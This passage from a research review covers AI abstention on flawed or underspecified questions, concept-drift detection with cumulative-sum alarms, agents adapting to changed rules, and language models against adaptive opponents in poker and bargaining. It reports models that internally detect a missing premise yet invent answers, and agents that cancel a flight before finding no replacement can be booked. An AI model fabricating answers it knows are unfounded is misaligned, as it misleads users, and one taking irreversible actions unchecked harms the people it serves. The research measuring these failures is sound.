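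The effect of reasoning training persists in newer open models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. They also abstained less reliably than people did, although the comparison favors the people, who saw examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable."

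Recent proprietary models have trouble abstaining when all of a question's answer options are wrong. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the correct option was present, they abstained on 0 to 63 percent of the questions. Replacing it with a wrong option, which made abstaining the only right response, raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra.

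The models therefore differed greatly in how readily they abstained, but much less in how much this depended on whether a correct answer was available. Hard questions may partly explain this, since a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing.

An agent that misses a flaw can do more damage than a model that only answers questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tool-use tasks, such as managing files or travel bookings. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflict between two records, that makes it wrong to act on one of them. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the flawed one. A model that always acts or never acts scores 0, and one that acts at random with probability q scores q(1 − q), which is at most 25 percent.

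Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50 percent. Skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. Some agents recognized the problem too late, for example finding that they couldn't book a replacement flight only after canceling the original.

### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A model that answers a flawed question may have missed the flaw, or recognized it and answered anyway. Four groups of researchers tried to distinguish these explanations by measuring separately whether a model recognizes the flaw and whether it declines to answer.

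In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models math problems with missing conditions or other flaws. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity during reasoning to distinguish flawed problems from sound ones.

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` causes an error because `startswith` works on text, not numbers. Before the model writes its first word, their probe measures the model's activity along a single direction, based on the average difference between impossible and possible questions.

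In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another language model to check whether a model recognized in its written reasoning that information was missing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models directly whether questions were ambiguous, and also gave them the same questions to answer normally.

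| Study | Evidence of recognition | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, flawed math | Probe accuracy mostly above 80 percent by the end of the reasoning | Abstained on 17 to 54 percent |
| Du and Hu, impossible math and code | Average probe AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models | No explicit refusals among 50 impossible questions in each test |
| Gu and colleagues, missing information | Qwen3-Thinking recognized the gap in 77.8 percent of cases | Abstained on 63.6 percent, after training to do so |
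| Su and Cardie, ambiguous questions | Most models identified ambiguous questions correctly, often 60 to 80 percent of them | Asked a clarifying question at most about 5 percent of the time |

The figures on recognition and abstention are not always directly comparable. Some models in Du and Hu's tests replied that the cotangent is undefined, which is a good response but not a refusal, so the absence of explicit refusals doesn't mean that the models failed every time. Su and Cardie's recognition figure overstates how well their models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions and labeled many of them ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would identify all the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie also tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

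The gap in Gu and colleagues' study is harder to dismiss, because the evidence of recognition is in the model's own reasoning. Before the training, the same model abstained on only 21.1 percent of the underspecified questions. A different kind of training almost eliminated the gap by requiring the model to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't.

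*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) shows that little training may be needed. One example in the paper is a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, where the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute but the initial rate is missing. The small reasoning model Qwen3-4B often detects gaps like this one. But even when its reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

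The researchers had the model attempt this one problem 32 times per round. At each word, they compared its probabilities with those of a frozen copy that was also instructed to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. They adjusted the model to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. After ten rounds, and without the instruction, the model responded correctly to 86 percent of unanswerable questions in math, history and science, up from 47 percent. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91 to 87 percent.

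Li and Gu trained a model for ten rounds on one payphone problem with the rate missing, and it became better at abstaining when questions lacked needed information, including history questions. Abstention didn't improve when they trained on the same problem with the rate restored. So little training on a payphone problem can hardly have taught the model to find gaps in history questions, so it could probably find many of them already.

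One likely reason models answer anyway is that their training, like the usual scoring of tests, rewards finished answers. Du and Hu suggest that a model can also represent a question as impossible without triggering the mechanism it was trained to use for refusing harmful requests. That refusal depends on its own direction in the model's activity. The cosine between this direction and the one for impossible questions averaged 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

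### Whether a successful probe shows that a model knows

Du and Hu use "the model knows" to mean that a simple method can extract the information from the model's activity. They stress that the model may not use that information when it answers. Similarly, an accountant may find signs of fraud in a firm's ledger that nobody at the firm has noticed.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, because it learns any difference between the two groups of questions. For instance, deleting a condition makes a problem shorter, so a probe could separate the groups by length alone. When Du and Hu matched the lengths in one set of math problems, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.80. It also separated impossible questions from possible ones much better than hard ones from easy ones (0.96 against 0.61), so it wasn't mainly detecting difficulty.

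Changing the signal gives stronger evidence than reading it. When Du and Hu pushed a model's activity toward the direction for impossible questions, the model treated more valid questions as invalid, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. In the clearest cases, the share of responses that changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with a random push of the same size. But the effect was that strong in only 10 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and direction of push, and none of those 10 involved questions whose answer was missing from a passage. The signal can therefore influence behavior, at least for some models and formal errors.

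These models often didn't know that a question was flawed, if knowing means using the information without outside help. A firm may not need to settle whether the models know, since outside help can make them abstain more often. Liu and colleagues monitored the models' internal activity and steered them toward abstaining when that activity indicated a flaw. This raised abstention on flawed problems to between 61 and 78 percent, and accuracy on sound problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

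Such a probe needs labeled examples, which are easy to produce for math because a program can delete a number from each of thousands of problems. There is no similar way to mass-produce examples of markets that are about to change. And if an honest supplier and a bluffing one send identical emails, no probe can tell them apart, because the emails produce the same activity in the model.

### Letting models draw their own boundaries

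Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, let the models decide which questions they should decline, whereas people decided this in all the earlier experiments. Each of five models wrote 450 tasks it considered feasible and 450 it considered infeasible for a specific reason, such as missing context or an event after its training. The researchers then gave each model 800 of its own tasks to either complete or decline with a reason. A model was consistent if it completed the tasks it had called feasible and declined the others for the reason it had given earlier.

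The highest agreement was 80 percent, which GPT-4o and Mistral Large each reached with a different prompt. GPT-4o was consistent on 90 percent of the tasks about ambiguity, but on only 64 percent of those about missing or incoherent context. In half of the cases where it changed its reason for declining a task, it switched between a problem with the context and a limit of its own abilities, which call for different responses.

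Some of this disagreement may have causes other than poor self-knowledge. A model that tries to write an impossible task may accidentally write a possible one, and completing it is then the right response. Agreement doesn't prove good self-knowledge either, because a model could be wrong about its limits both times. The study's models date from 2024, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence about current ones.

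### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a question is beyond their abilities. In the first draft of its Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also told its models to ask a clarifying question when a request is too unclear. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, and to handle the limits of its expertise responsibly.

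A model can follow these instructions only if it recognizes its uncertainty and acts on it. In the experiments above, models often failed to act on their uncertainty, even when a prompt explicitly allowed them to abstain.

### Questions about a world that reacts

Very little of this evidence concerns nonstationary, adversarial or reflexive problems. AbstentionBench's stale category comes closest, but a model can handle a stale question by noticing that the answer may have changed since its training, without recognizing that a relationship has changed, such as full warehouses now predicting a price increase instead of a cut. None of AbstentionBench's other five categories specifically covers an opponent who adapts or a prediction that changes its own outcome, and neither do any of the eight reasons for holding back in *AgentAbstain* or the eleven reasons for infeasibility in Kale and Nadadur's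 study.

Answerability is also the wrong test for many such problems. Whether the price of brackets will fall this month is a clear question that will have a definite answer by the end of it. Past prices may be a good guide, but not if the firm's order is large enough to move the price or the supplier has learned the firm's habits. A model that is excellent at spotting flawed questions could still fail to flag this problem, because the question itself is not flawed.

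Researchers could adapt the paired tasks of *AgentAbstain* to test whether a model can tell from the task description what kind of question it faces. One version of a purchasing task could involve buying 200 brackets and the other buying the supplier's entire stock. Another pair could differ only in whether the supplier can see the firm's past orders, and a third in whether a tariff took effect after the last invoice. A model would get credit only if it relied on past prices in the ordinary version and changed its method in the other. This would test whether a model understands the significance of a detail it is given. A separate test could leave the detail out and check whether the model asks for it.

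## Recognizing that the environment has changed

Often the task description doesn't mention a change, because nobody involved has noticed it yet. The purchasing assistant then has to detect the tariff from the invoices it receives or from its own mistakes. Researchers study this problem under the name "concept drift", which in its broad sense also covers changes in the inputs alone.

### Changed inputs, changed relations and shocks

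The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes *virtual drift*, a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), from *real drift*, a change in the probability of each outcome given the input, P(Y | X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions from its customers' social and economic circumstances. If the mix of customers changes, P(X) changes, even if people in the same circumstances behave as before.

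For the purchasing assistant, virtual drift might start when the firm signs up dozens of small suppliers whose warehouses are rarely full. The tariff caused real drift because it reversed the relation between full warehouses and price cuts.

A change can also be a one-off shock. Suppose a flood closes a steel mill for two weeks, and bracket prices jump even if the warehouses are full. When the mill reopens, the old relation between stock and prices holds again. Retraining the assistant on those two weeks would make it worse, although retraining after a tariff would help. Other changes happen gradually, so old and new cases are mixed for a while, and some recur, like a shortage every winter.

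*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that a detector without access to the correct answers, such as one based on novelty scores, can't detect a change that leaves the inputs the same. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) points out that a change in the inputs can still be a useful early warning when the correct answers arrive late.

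### Counting errors

A simple way to detect a change from results is to keep a running total of errors, as a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector does. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major field use of the version for yes-or-no outcomes was in surgery, where researchers tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved away from an acceptable baseline.

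Suppose the assistant is normally wrong on 10 percent of its forecasts, and the firm wants to know quickly if that rises to 30 percent. Each time a result arrives, a program adds 1 to a running total if the forecast was wrong, then subtracts 0.2 either way. The program never lets the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.

A wrong forecast therefore raises the total by 0.8, and a right one lowers it by 0.2. At a 10 percent error rate, the average step is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.1, so the total stays near zero. At 30 percent, the average step is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.1, so the total should take about 30 results to reach 3. The exact average is lower, about 25, because the total can't fall below zero, so a run of right forecasts can't offset later errors.

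A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones slower. These are the exact averages for a total that starts at zero:

| Alarm threshold | Results until a false alarm, at 10 percent errors | Results until a real alarm, at 30 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 15 |
| 3 | 908 | 25 |
| 4 | 4,280 | 34 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about ten results to the delay and makes false alarms almost five times rarer. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a general bound with the same pattern, in which the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold.

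According to *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), if the firm knows the error rates before and after the change, a cumulative-sum detector tuned to them has the shortest possible worst-case delay. For rates of 10 and 30 percent, that detector would subtract about 0.19 instead of 0.2. But a firm rarely knows in advance how much the error rate will rise. If the tariff raises it only to 20 percent, the total has no upward trend with 0.2 subtracted, and the alarm takes about 68 results on average.

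The detector also can't distinguish a temporary shock from a lasting change. Three wrong forecasts in a row raise the total from zero to 2.4, and it falls back toward zero if conditions return to normal. A fourth raises it to 3.2 and sets off the alarm, so a flood that spoils four forecasts in a row produces the same alarm as a lasting tariff.

How long it takes to collect 25 results depends on the business. A firm that forecasts one price a month would need about two years. A firm that forecasts the prices of 50 kinds of part each month would probably have enough results after the first month, but one bad month could make many of those forecasts wrong at once and cause a false alarm.

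### Finding out which kind of change it was

An alarm based on errors doesn't reveal why the errors rose. The relation may have changed, or the firm may be dealing with more suppliers of a kind the assistant was always bad at predicting.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) separates these explanations by training two classifiers to predict whether a case comes from an older or a more recent period. One uses only the input, and the other also uses the outcome. If the input alone is enough to predict the period, the inputs have changed. If adding the outcome improves the predictions, the relation between input and outcome has changed. After the tariff, a full warehouse followed by a price increase suggests a recent case, but a full warehouse alone does not. When the two periods have almost no similar inputs, the method reports that they can't be compared, because there are too few old cases to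 show what used to happen with inputs like the recent ones.

Oda tested the method on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, in which any change came halfway through. A detector that looked only at inputs missed every change in the relation. Detectors that counted errors sometimes raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, which would have led an engineer to retrain a model that was still correct. Oda's method had no false alarms or misses in 40 runs and identified the kind of change every time, though its true error rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. But it was slow, needing 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. A rival method, WATCH, needed only 34 to 51 cases for the sharpest changes but missed three of five subtler ones.

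Knowing the kind of change helped avoid unnecessary labeling and retraining. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labeled cases and raised accuracy only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. After one of the changes in the relation between inputs and labels, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent.

When outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, Oda's method took 2,300 cases instead of 1,300 to detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, but it detected changed inputs as quickly as before. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests using substitutes for missing outcomes, such as labels from rules of thumb or other models. The firm could use next week's supplier quote in place of the month-end price. This works only as long as quotes track final prices, and a tariff might change that link too.

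### Rules that change without notice

A language model may not need 25 errors to detect a change, because it can read an error message, notice a new line on an invoice, or run its own test. But it may detect a change without being able to identify what changed, and a model that can do both may still carry on when it should stop or ask for help.

Current models can recognize a change very well when the evidence is clear. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure mental flexibility. The player matches cards by color, shape or number without knowing which one counts, and learns after each card whether the match was right. After five right answers in a row, the rule changes without notice. When the researchers described the cards in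 text, the best models matched or exceeded the range of 11 human participants. When they showed the cards as pictures, weaker models often stopped following a rule they had found or went back to one they had ruled out.

The feedback in this test is immediate and never wrong, and there are only three or four possible rules. A single error after a run of successes is therefore strong evidence that the rule has changed. The test is also famous, so the models may have expected the change.

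*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the rules much harder to find. In each of its 256 episodes, an agent takes a role such as production planner and handles 96 cases in 12 batches. Each case lists eight measurements, and the agent picks one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule based on three of the measurements determines how many points each action earns. Before each batch, the agent can create up to 16 test cases and see how many points every action would earn.

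The rule changes once, after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, and nobody tells the agent. One of the three measurements stops mattering and a new one replaces it, while another starts to have the opposite effect. In one episode, falling output on a production line at first called for stronger action, but after the change rising output did.

The researchers asked each agent, just before the change and again at the end, which measurements mattered and in which direction. They scored change recognition out of 100 by comparing the differences between the two reports with what had really changed. Calibrated accuracy measures decision quality, with random choices scoring 0 and perfect ones 100.

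| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Episodes with identical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 33.3% |

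The six models that had been doing better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. They recovered only partly, and in the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its earlier level, although it received its scores after every batch.

Across all eight models, the two reports were identical in 36.3 percent of the episodes in which the agent completed both. The agents may still have noticed something in those episodes, because the question was which measurements mattered, and an agent could see its score fall without having a better theory. Different reports also don't prove that an agent noticed, since the weakest models were close to guessing both times.

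Agents found a replaced measurement about three times as often as a reversed one. In the production episode, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported which measurement was new but kept the old direction for output, even though it had run two test cases that differed only in output and showed the opposite direction.

When Wang and colleagues required seven of the models to run tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from about 43 to 63 per episode, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the seven got better at naming the change. Qwen3.8-27B improved the most, from 25.9 to 38.7, but its decisions were only one point more accurate.

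Leaving past cases and their results in view helped more, raising accuracy by an average of 10.3 points. The models apparently made better use of evidence they were given than of evidence they had to collect. Qwen3.8-27B was again the exception and did worse, possibly because it relied on results from before the change. Average accuracy was only 5.3 points higher when the rule didn't change than when it did, so much of the difficulty was in learning the rule at all.

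Stronger models were clearly better at recognizing the change, but newer models were not necessarily good at it. GPT-6 Luna, which is in the same family as GPT-6 Sol, recognized about a fifth as much as Sol did.

### When a working method stops working

The agents in *AdaExploreBench* had to infer a change from their scores. Agents that type commands into a computer usually get more direct evidence, such as a message that access to a folder is denied.

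In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 solve such tasks, identified the assumptions its solutions relied on, and changed the computer so that one of them no longer held. For example, if a solution saved its output in a certain folder, the new version of the task might make that folder read-only. The researchers left the goal unchanged and kept only versions in which the old solution failed but GPT-5.5 could still find another.

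On the main set of 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 percent on the original tasks to 53.4 percent on the changed versions. A model's success rate on the original tasks poorly predicted how well it handled the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5 to 61.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4 to 74.2 percent.

The models nearly always ran into the altered part of the system. To see how they responded, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each attempt by whether the model recognized the change, diagnosed it and revised its method.

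| Model | Recognized | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, but Grok-4.20 worked out the cause much less often. Weaker models tended to retry what had just failed. The comparison may favor GPT-5.5, which helped build the tasks and judged the attempts, but the gap between how often Grok-4.20 recognized the change and how often it worked out the cause doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's performance.

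When the instructions described the change but not how to deal with it, the models recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the lost performance. The rest of the loss came from tasks that were harder even for a model that knew what had changed. More reasoning helped some models discover the change themselves. GPT-5.4-mini lost 44.0 points at low reasoning effort and 32.6 at high, but Kimi-2.6 did worse on changed tasks at high effort than at medium.

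Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap between discovering a solution and using it. They left solutions where agents would come across them. On one set of command-line tasks, agents discovered the solution in 79 to 81 percent of attempts and used it in 37 to 50 percent. This is weaker evidence of a failure to adapt, because agents may have ignored the solution if they considered using it to be cheating.

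Training can narrow the gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on the changed ones. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on the changed test tasks reached 29.5 percent. It rose to 37.9 percent when the model also had to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Success on the original tasks improved too. The gains were much smaller on a harder set of tasks, where success on changed versions rose from 2.7 percent with ordinary training to 5.0 percent with the mixed set.

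A developer can also leave the model unchanged and keep its beliefs about the environment in a separate record. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes down rules of the form "in condition C, action A leads to result Y." The system acts on a rule only after several independent tests support it, and narrows or withdraws the rule when later results contradict it.

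In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to get through a locked door in a small grid world, and the key that opened the door changed after 20 of 40 rounds. In the version of the game where the model's ordinary expectations worked about half the time, the system succeeded in 83.3 percent of rounds before the switch and 78.3 percent after it. A system that could not use learned rules succeeded in about half of the rounds both before and after. In the two harder versions of the game, the system did better after the switch, partly because it was still learning the other rules during the early rounds.

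Without experiments, the system did no better than the unaided model, because its rules never gained enough support. Trying another key takes a few moves in a game, but a purchasing assistant might have to place an order to test a rule about prices. Real outcomes are also noisy, so one wrong forecast shouldn't be enough to discard a rule that is right 90 percent of the time. The researchers suggest statistical tests for such settings. One option would be a cumulative sum test for each rule.

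### Preparing for a change before it comes

Even quick recognition can come too late if the remedy takes time. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) puts models in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the simulation ends if the cash runs out. Each month, the model can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do nothing. Money takes one to six months to arrive, and raising it depends on market conditions, which follow real economic history with the dates removed so that a model can't recognize a particular recession.

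Han and colleagues report that 16 percent of runs lasted to the end, though the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19 percent. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when good conditions turned bad. Two finance professionals who played the same simulation both survived. They had raised a lot of cash in the first 20 months, while most of the models had built up little reserve before the downturn.

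GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1 percent of its months and never survived. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never closed the books, and it put off raising money until the cash was almost gone. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B built up a reserve and survived four of its five runs, while the larger model survived one of five. With so few runs, the difference could be luck, but it gives no reason to expect a larger model to prepare better. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, too, Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on the middle-sized grid and lost to it on the other two.

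The simulation doesn't show whether the models recognized the downturn. An agent could recognize it in month 45 and still go bankrupt because investors had become cautious and it couldn't raise money.

### Stopping or asking for help

| Study | Noticing a change | Saying what changed | Stopping or asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Indirectly, by how soon the model found the new rule | No | No |
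| *AdaExploreBench* | Indirectly, by scores and by whether reports changed | Yes | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *EvoBelief* | Indirectly, by success after the switch | Partly, through the record of rules | No |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | No |

The empty last column matters for a firm because an assistant that can't work out what a tariff has changed could still avoid losses by handing its orders to a buyer. The agents in the command-line tasks and the company simulation had nobody to ask. *AdaExploreBench* let agents skip a case for zero points, but it didn't separately score whether they skipped the right cases. In one case after the change, GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated direction, chose the strongest action and lost 0.33 points. The best action would have earned 0.5 points, and skipping would have earned zero.

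A firm could make this decision without the model by having the cumulative-sum alarm suspend automatic orders and send every forecast to a buyer until someone finds the cause. With the threshold at 3, a false alarm would interrupt automatic orders about once every 900 results. If the error rate did change to 30 percent, the firm would still act on about seven wrong forecasts before the alarm, plus any other wrong ones whose results had not yet come in.

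## Recognizing an opponent who adapts

A supplier, unlike a tariff, can change tactics when the firm notices it. A sales manager who guesses that the firm investigates after a run of wrong forecasts can mislead the purchasing assistant just rarely enough to avoid an investigation. The sales manager also deals with the firm every month and can keep learning how the assistant behaves, whereas someone who alters an image to fool a classifier needs to find only one input that the classifier gets wrong.

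### How a good record can hide a weakness

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins $1 from the other if the choices match and loses $1 if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 60 percent of the time. This player breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random. But an opponent who notices the habit can show heads every time, win 60 percent of the rounds, and gain an average of 20 cents a round.

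In a game like this, where perfect play breaks even, a strategy's *exploitability* is its average loss to the opponent best suited to beat it. The exploitability here is 0.2. It is zero for a player who flips a fair coin, because there is no habit for an opponent to learn. But both players average the same result against random opponents, even over a million rounds, so a good record may only mean that no opponent has looked for the weakness yet.

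Once someone does exploit it, the losses take a while to stand out from bad luck. After 100 rounds the player has lost about $20, roughly twice the typical swing from luck alone. An opponent who shows heads only 75 percent of the time wins 10 cents a round, and the losses then take about 400 rounds to stand out as clearly. By then they total $40, so a patient opponent who exploits the player less can win more before the losses stand out.

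Engineers can search for a weakness by training a program to find it. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by playing against itself. Players bid on how many copies of a digit everyone's hidden hands contain, and the others can challenge the bid. In the smallest two-player version, Solly lost an average of $4 per 100 hands to elite human players. They played only 100 hands and the standard error was $10, so the result is consistent with Solly having no weakness at all. A program trained only to beat a fixed copy of Solly won $12 per 100 hands over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of $3, and a better program might win more. The firm could test its purchasing assistant similarly by having another model play the supplier against a copy of it thousands of times.

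### Why a model might not notice an opponent

Ankit Maloo, in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* (2026), argues that language models are easy to exploit because they don't notice when someone is playing against them. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers train language models largely on people's judgments of a text in isolation.
2. In much professional work, a text is a move in a game. Its readers have their own interests, and they interpret it, react to it and learn from it.
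3. To hold up against such readers, a model has to detect that the situation is strategic, work out what each party wants, simulate their reactions, and choose an action that works across the plausible ones.
4. Good prompting can get a model through the last three of these tasks. But models have no built-in way to detect a strategic situation, especially one that looks cooperative.
5. An opponent can therefore probe a model, learn its habits and exploit them, and a more intelligent model would have the same problem.

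In Maloo's opening example, which involves no enemy, a new employee asks a chatbot to write to an overworked designer, and the chatbot drafts a polite request that says there is no rush. A friend judges the text and finds it perfect. A colleague who knows the designer simulates how the designer would respond, and predicts that the designer will put the request behind every one with a deadline.

Maloo calls work chess-like if its rules are fixed, nothing important is hidden and anyone can check the result, as with mathematical proofs, translation and invoice matching. Work is poker-like if the other side has private information and adapts. Chess has an opponent too, but the best move on a given board doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

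Many jobs combine both kinds of work. Maloo treats writing code as chess-like and finding out what a client really wants as poker-like. Code can also become poker-like, because thieves will target a payment program once it is in use, even if it passed all its tests. A model that sorted tasks by subject would miss these differences.

The first step of the argument is less true than it used to be because, as the essay's editor notes, developers also train models on results, though mainly in math and code, where nobody reacts to the answer. Researchers can test the rest of the argument, and most of the available tests use games.

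### Skill against a known opponent

A program built to handle hidden information can play well despite it. In 2019, Pluribus became the first program to beat humans at multiplayer no-limit Texas hold'em, the best-known form of poker. Whatever hand it held, it first calculated how it would act with every possible hand, then balanced its bets across all of them so that opponents could infer little from any one bet.

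Pluribus also suggests that a system can cope with an adaptive opponent without recognizing one. A player who flips a fair coin in matching pennies doesn't need to know whether anyone is studying the results. But the designers of Pluribus knew the game was poker, whose rules specify every card and legal bet, whereas nobody can list all the messages a supplier might send. Balanced play also has a firm guarantee only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which doesn't describe most business.

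*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest poker test of language models. Ten models played 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em. To reduce the role of luck, each pair played every series of deals twice and swapped cards the second time. The results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Each player started every hand with 100 big blinds, and GPT-5 mini lost nearly that many every 100 hands. The table shows how seven of the models did in poker, chess and Werewolf, a game of secret roles in which players persuade and deceive each other.

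| Model | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Chess rating (weakest model = 0) | Werewolf, rank among 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 933 | 3 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 1009 | not ranked |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 773 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 236 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 1297 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 1325 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 525 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, so a firm can't infer from one strategic game how a model will do in another. The poker averages also depend heavily on which other models played. GPT-5 mini alone accounts for about two-thirds of all losses. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third overall because it won by large margins against weak ones. GPT-5.2 was the only model to beat every other model.

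The models had an unusually good chance to adapt. They played in series of 100 hands with access to the full history, and they saw both players' cards after every hand. Their instructions were to start from theoretically sound play and depart from it to exploit the opponent's habits. But Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report totals and opening styles without comparing early hands with late ones, so GPT-5.2 may have won by adapting to its opponents or just by playing good poker from the first hand. And because the prompt specified the game and the goal, the results measure skill, not whether a model would recognize a strategic situation by itself.

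Even a clear label may not be enough for a model to recognize an opponent who adapts. Dewey and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 and o3, both now old models, played Liar's Poker against Solly, they generally assumed nobody was bluffing, even though they had the rules. Both also bid by a fixed calculation, which makes a player easier to read. Solly won 60 percent of the hands against GPT-4.1 and 55 percent against o3.

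In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested newer models against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to theoretically perfect poker. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with an ordinary prompt and 5.7 with the researchers' system. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 with the ordinary prompt and 8.0 with the system. Slumbot, a strong older poker program, had lost 19.4 to the same opponent.

The system identifies the situation for the model, which is some of the work that Maloo considers hardest. Before each decision, an ordinary program classifies the cards and the betting so far, using about 60 patterns of play. It then gives the model only the advice that applies, written by experienced poker players, and a short list of reasonable actions. The gain from a few paragraphs of written advice is evidence, at least for poker, against Maloo's view that the knowledge needed to beat an adaptive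 opponent is mostly missing from text. The gain fits better with his claim about detection, since the models did much better once the program had identified the situation for them.

Bargaining is closer to the purchasing assistant's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggle over an item that cost the seller 43 to make and that the buyer could pay up to 63 for. The copies negotiated 20 times in a row and could see their earlier negotiations. In most versions of the experiment, a model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five, so having the history didn't lead it to adapt.

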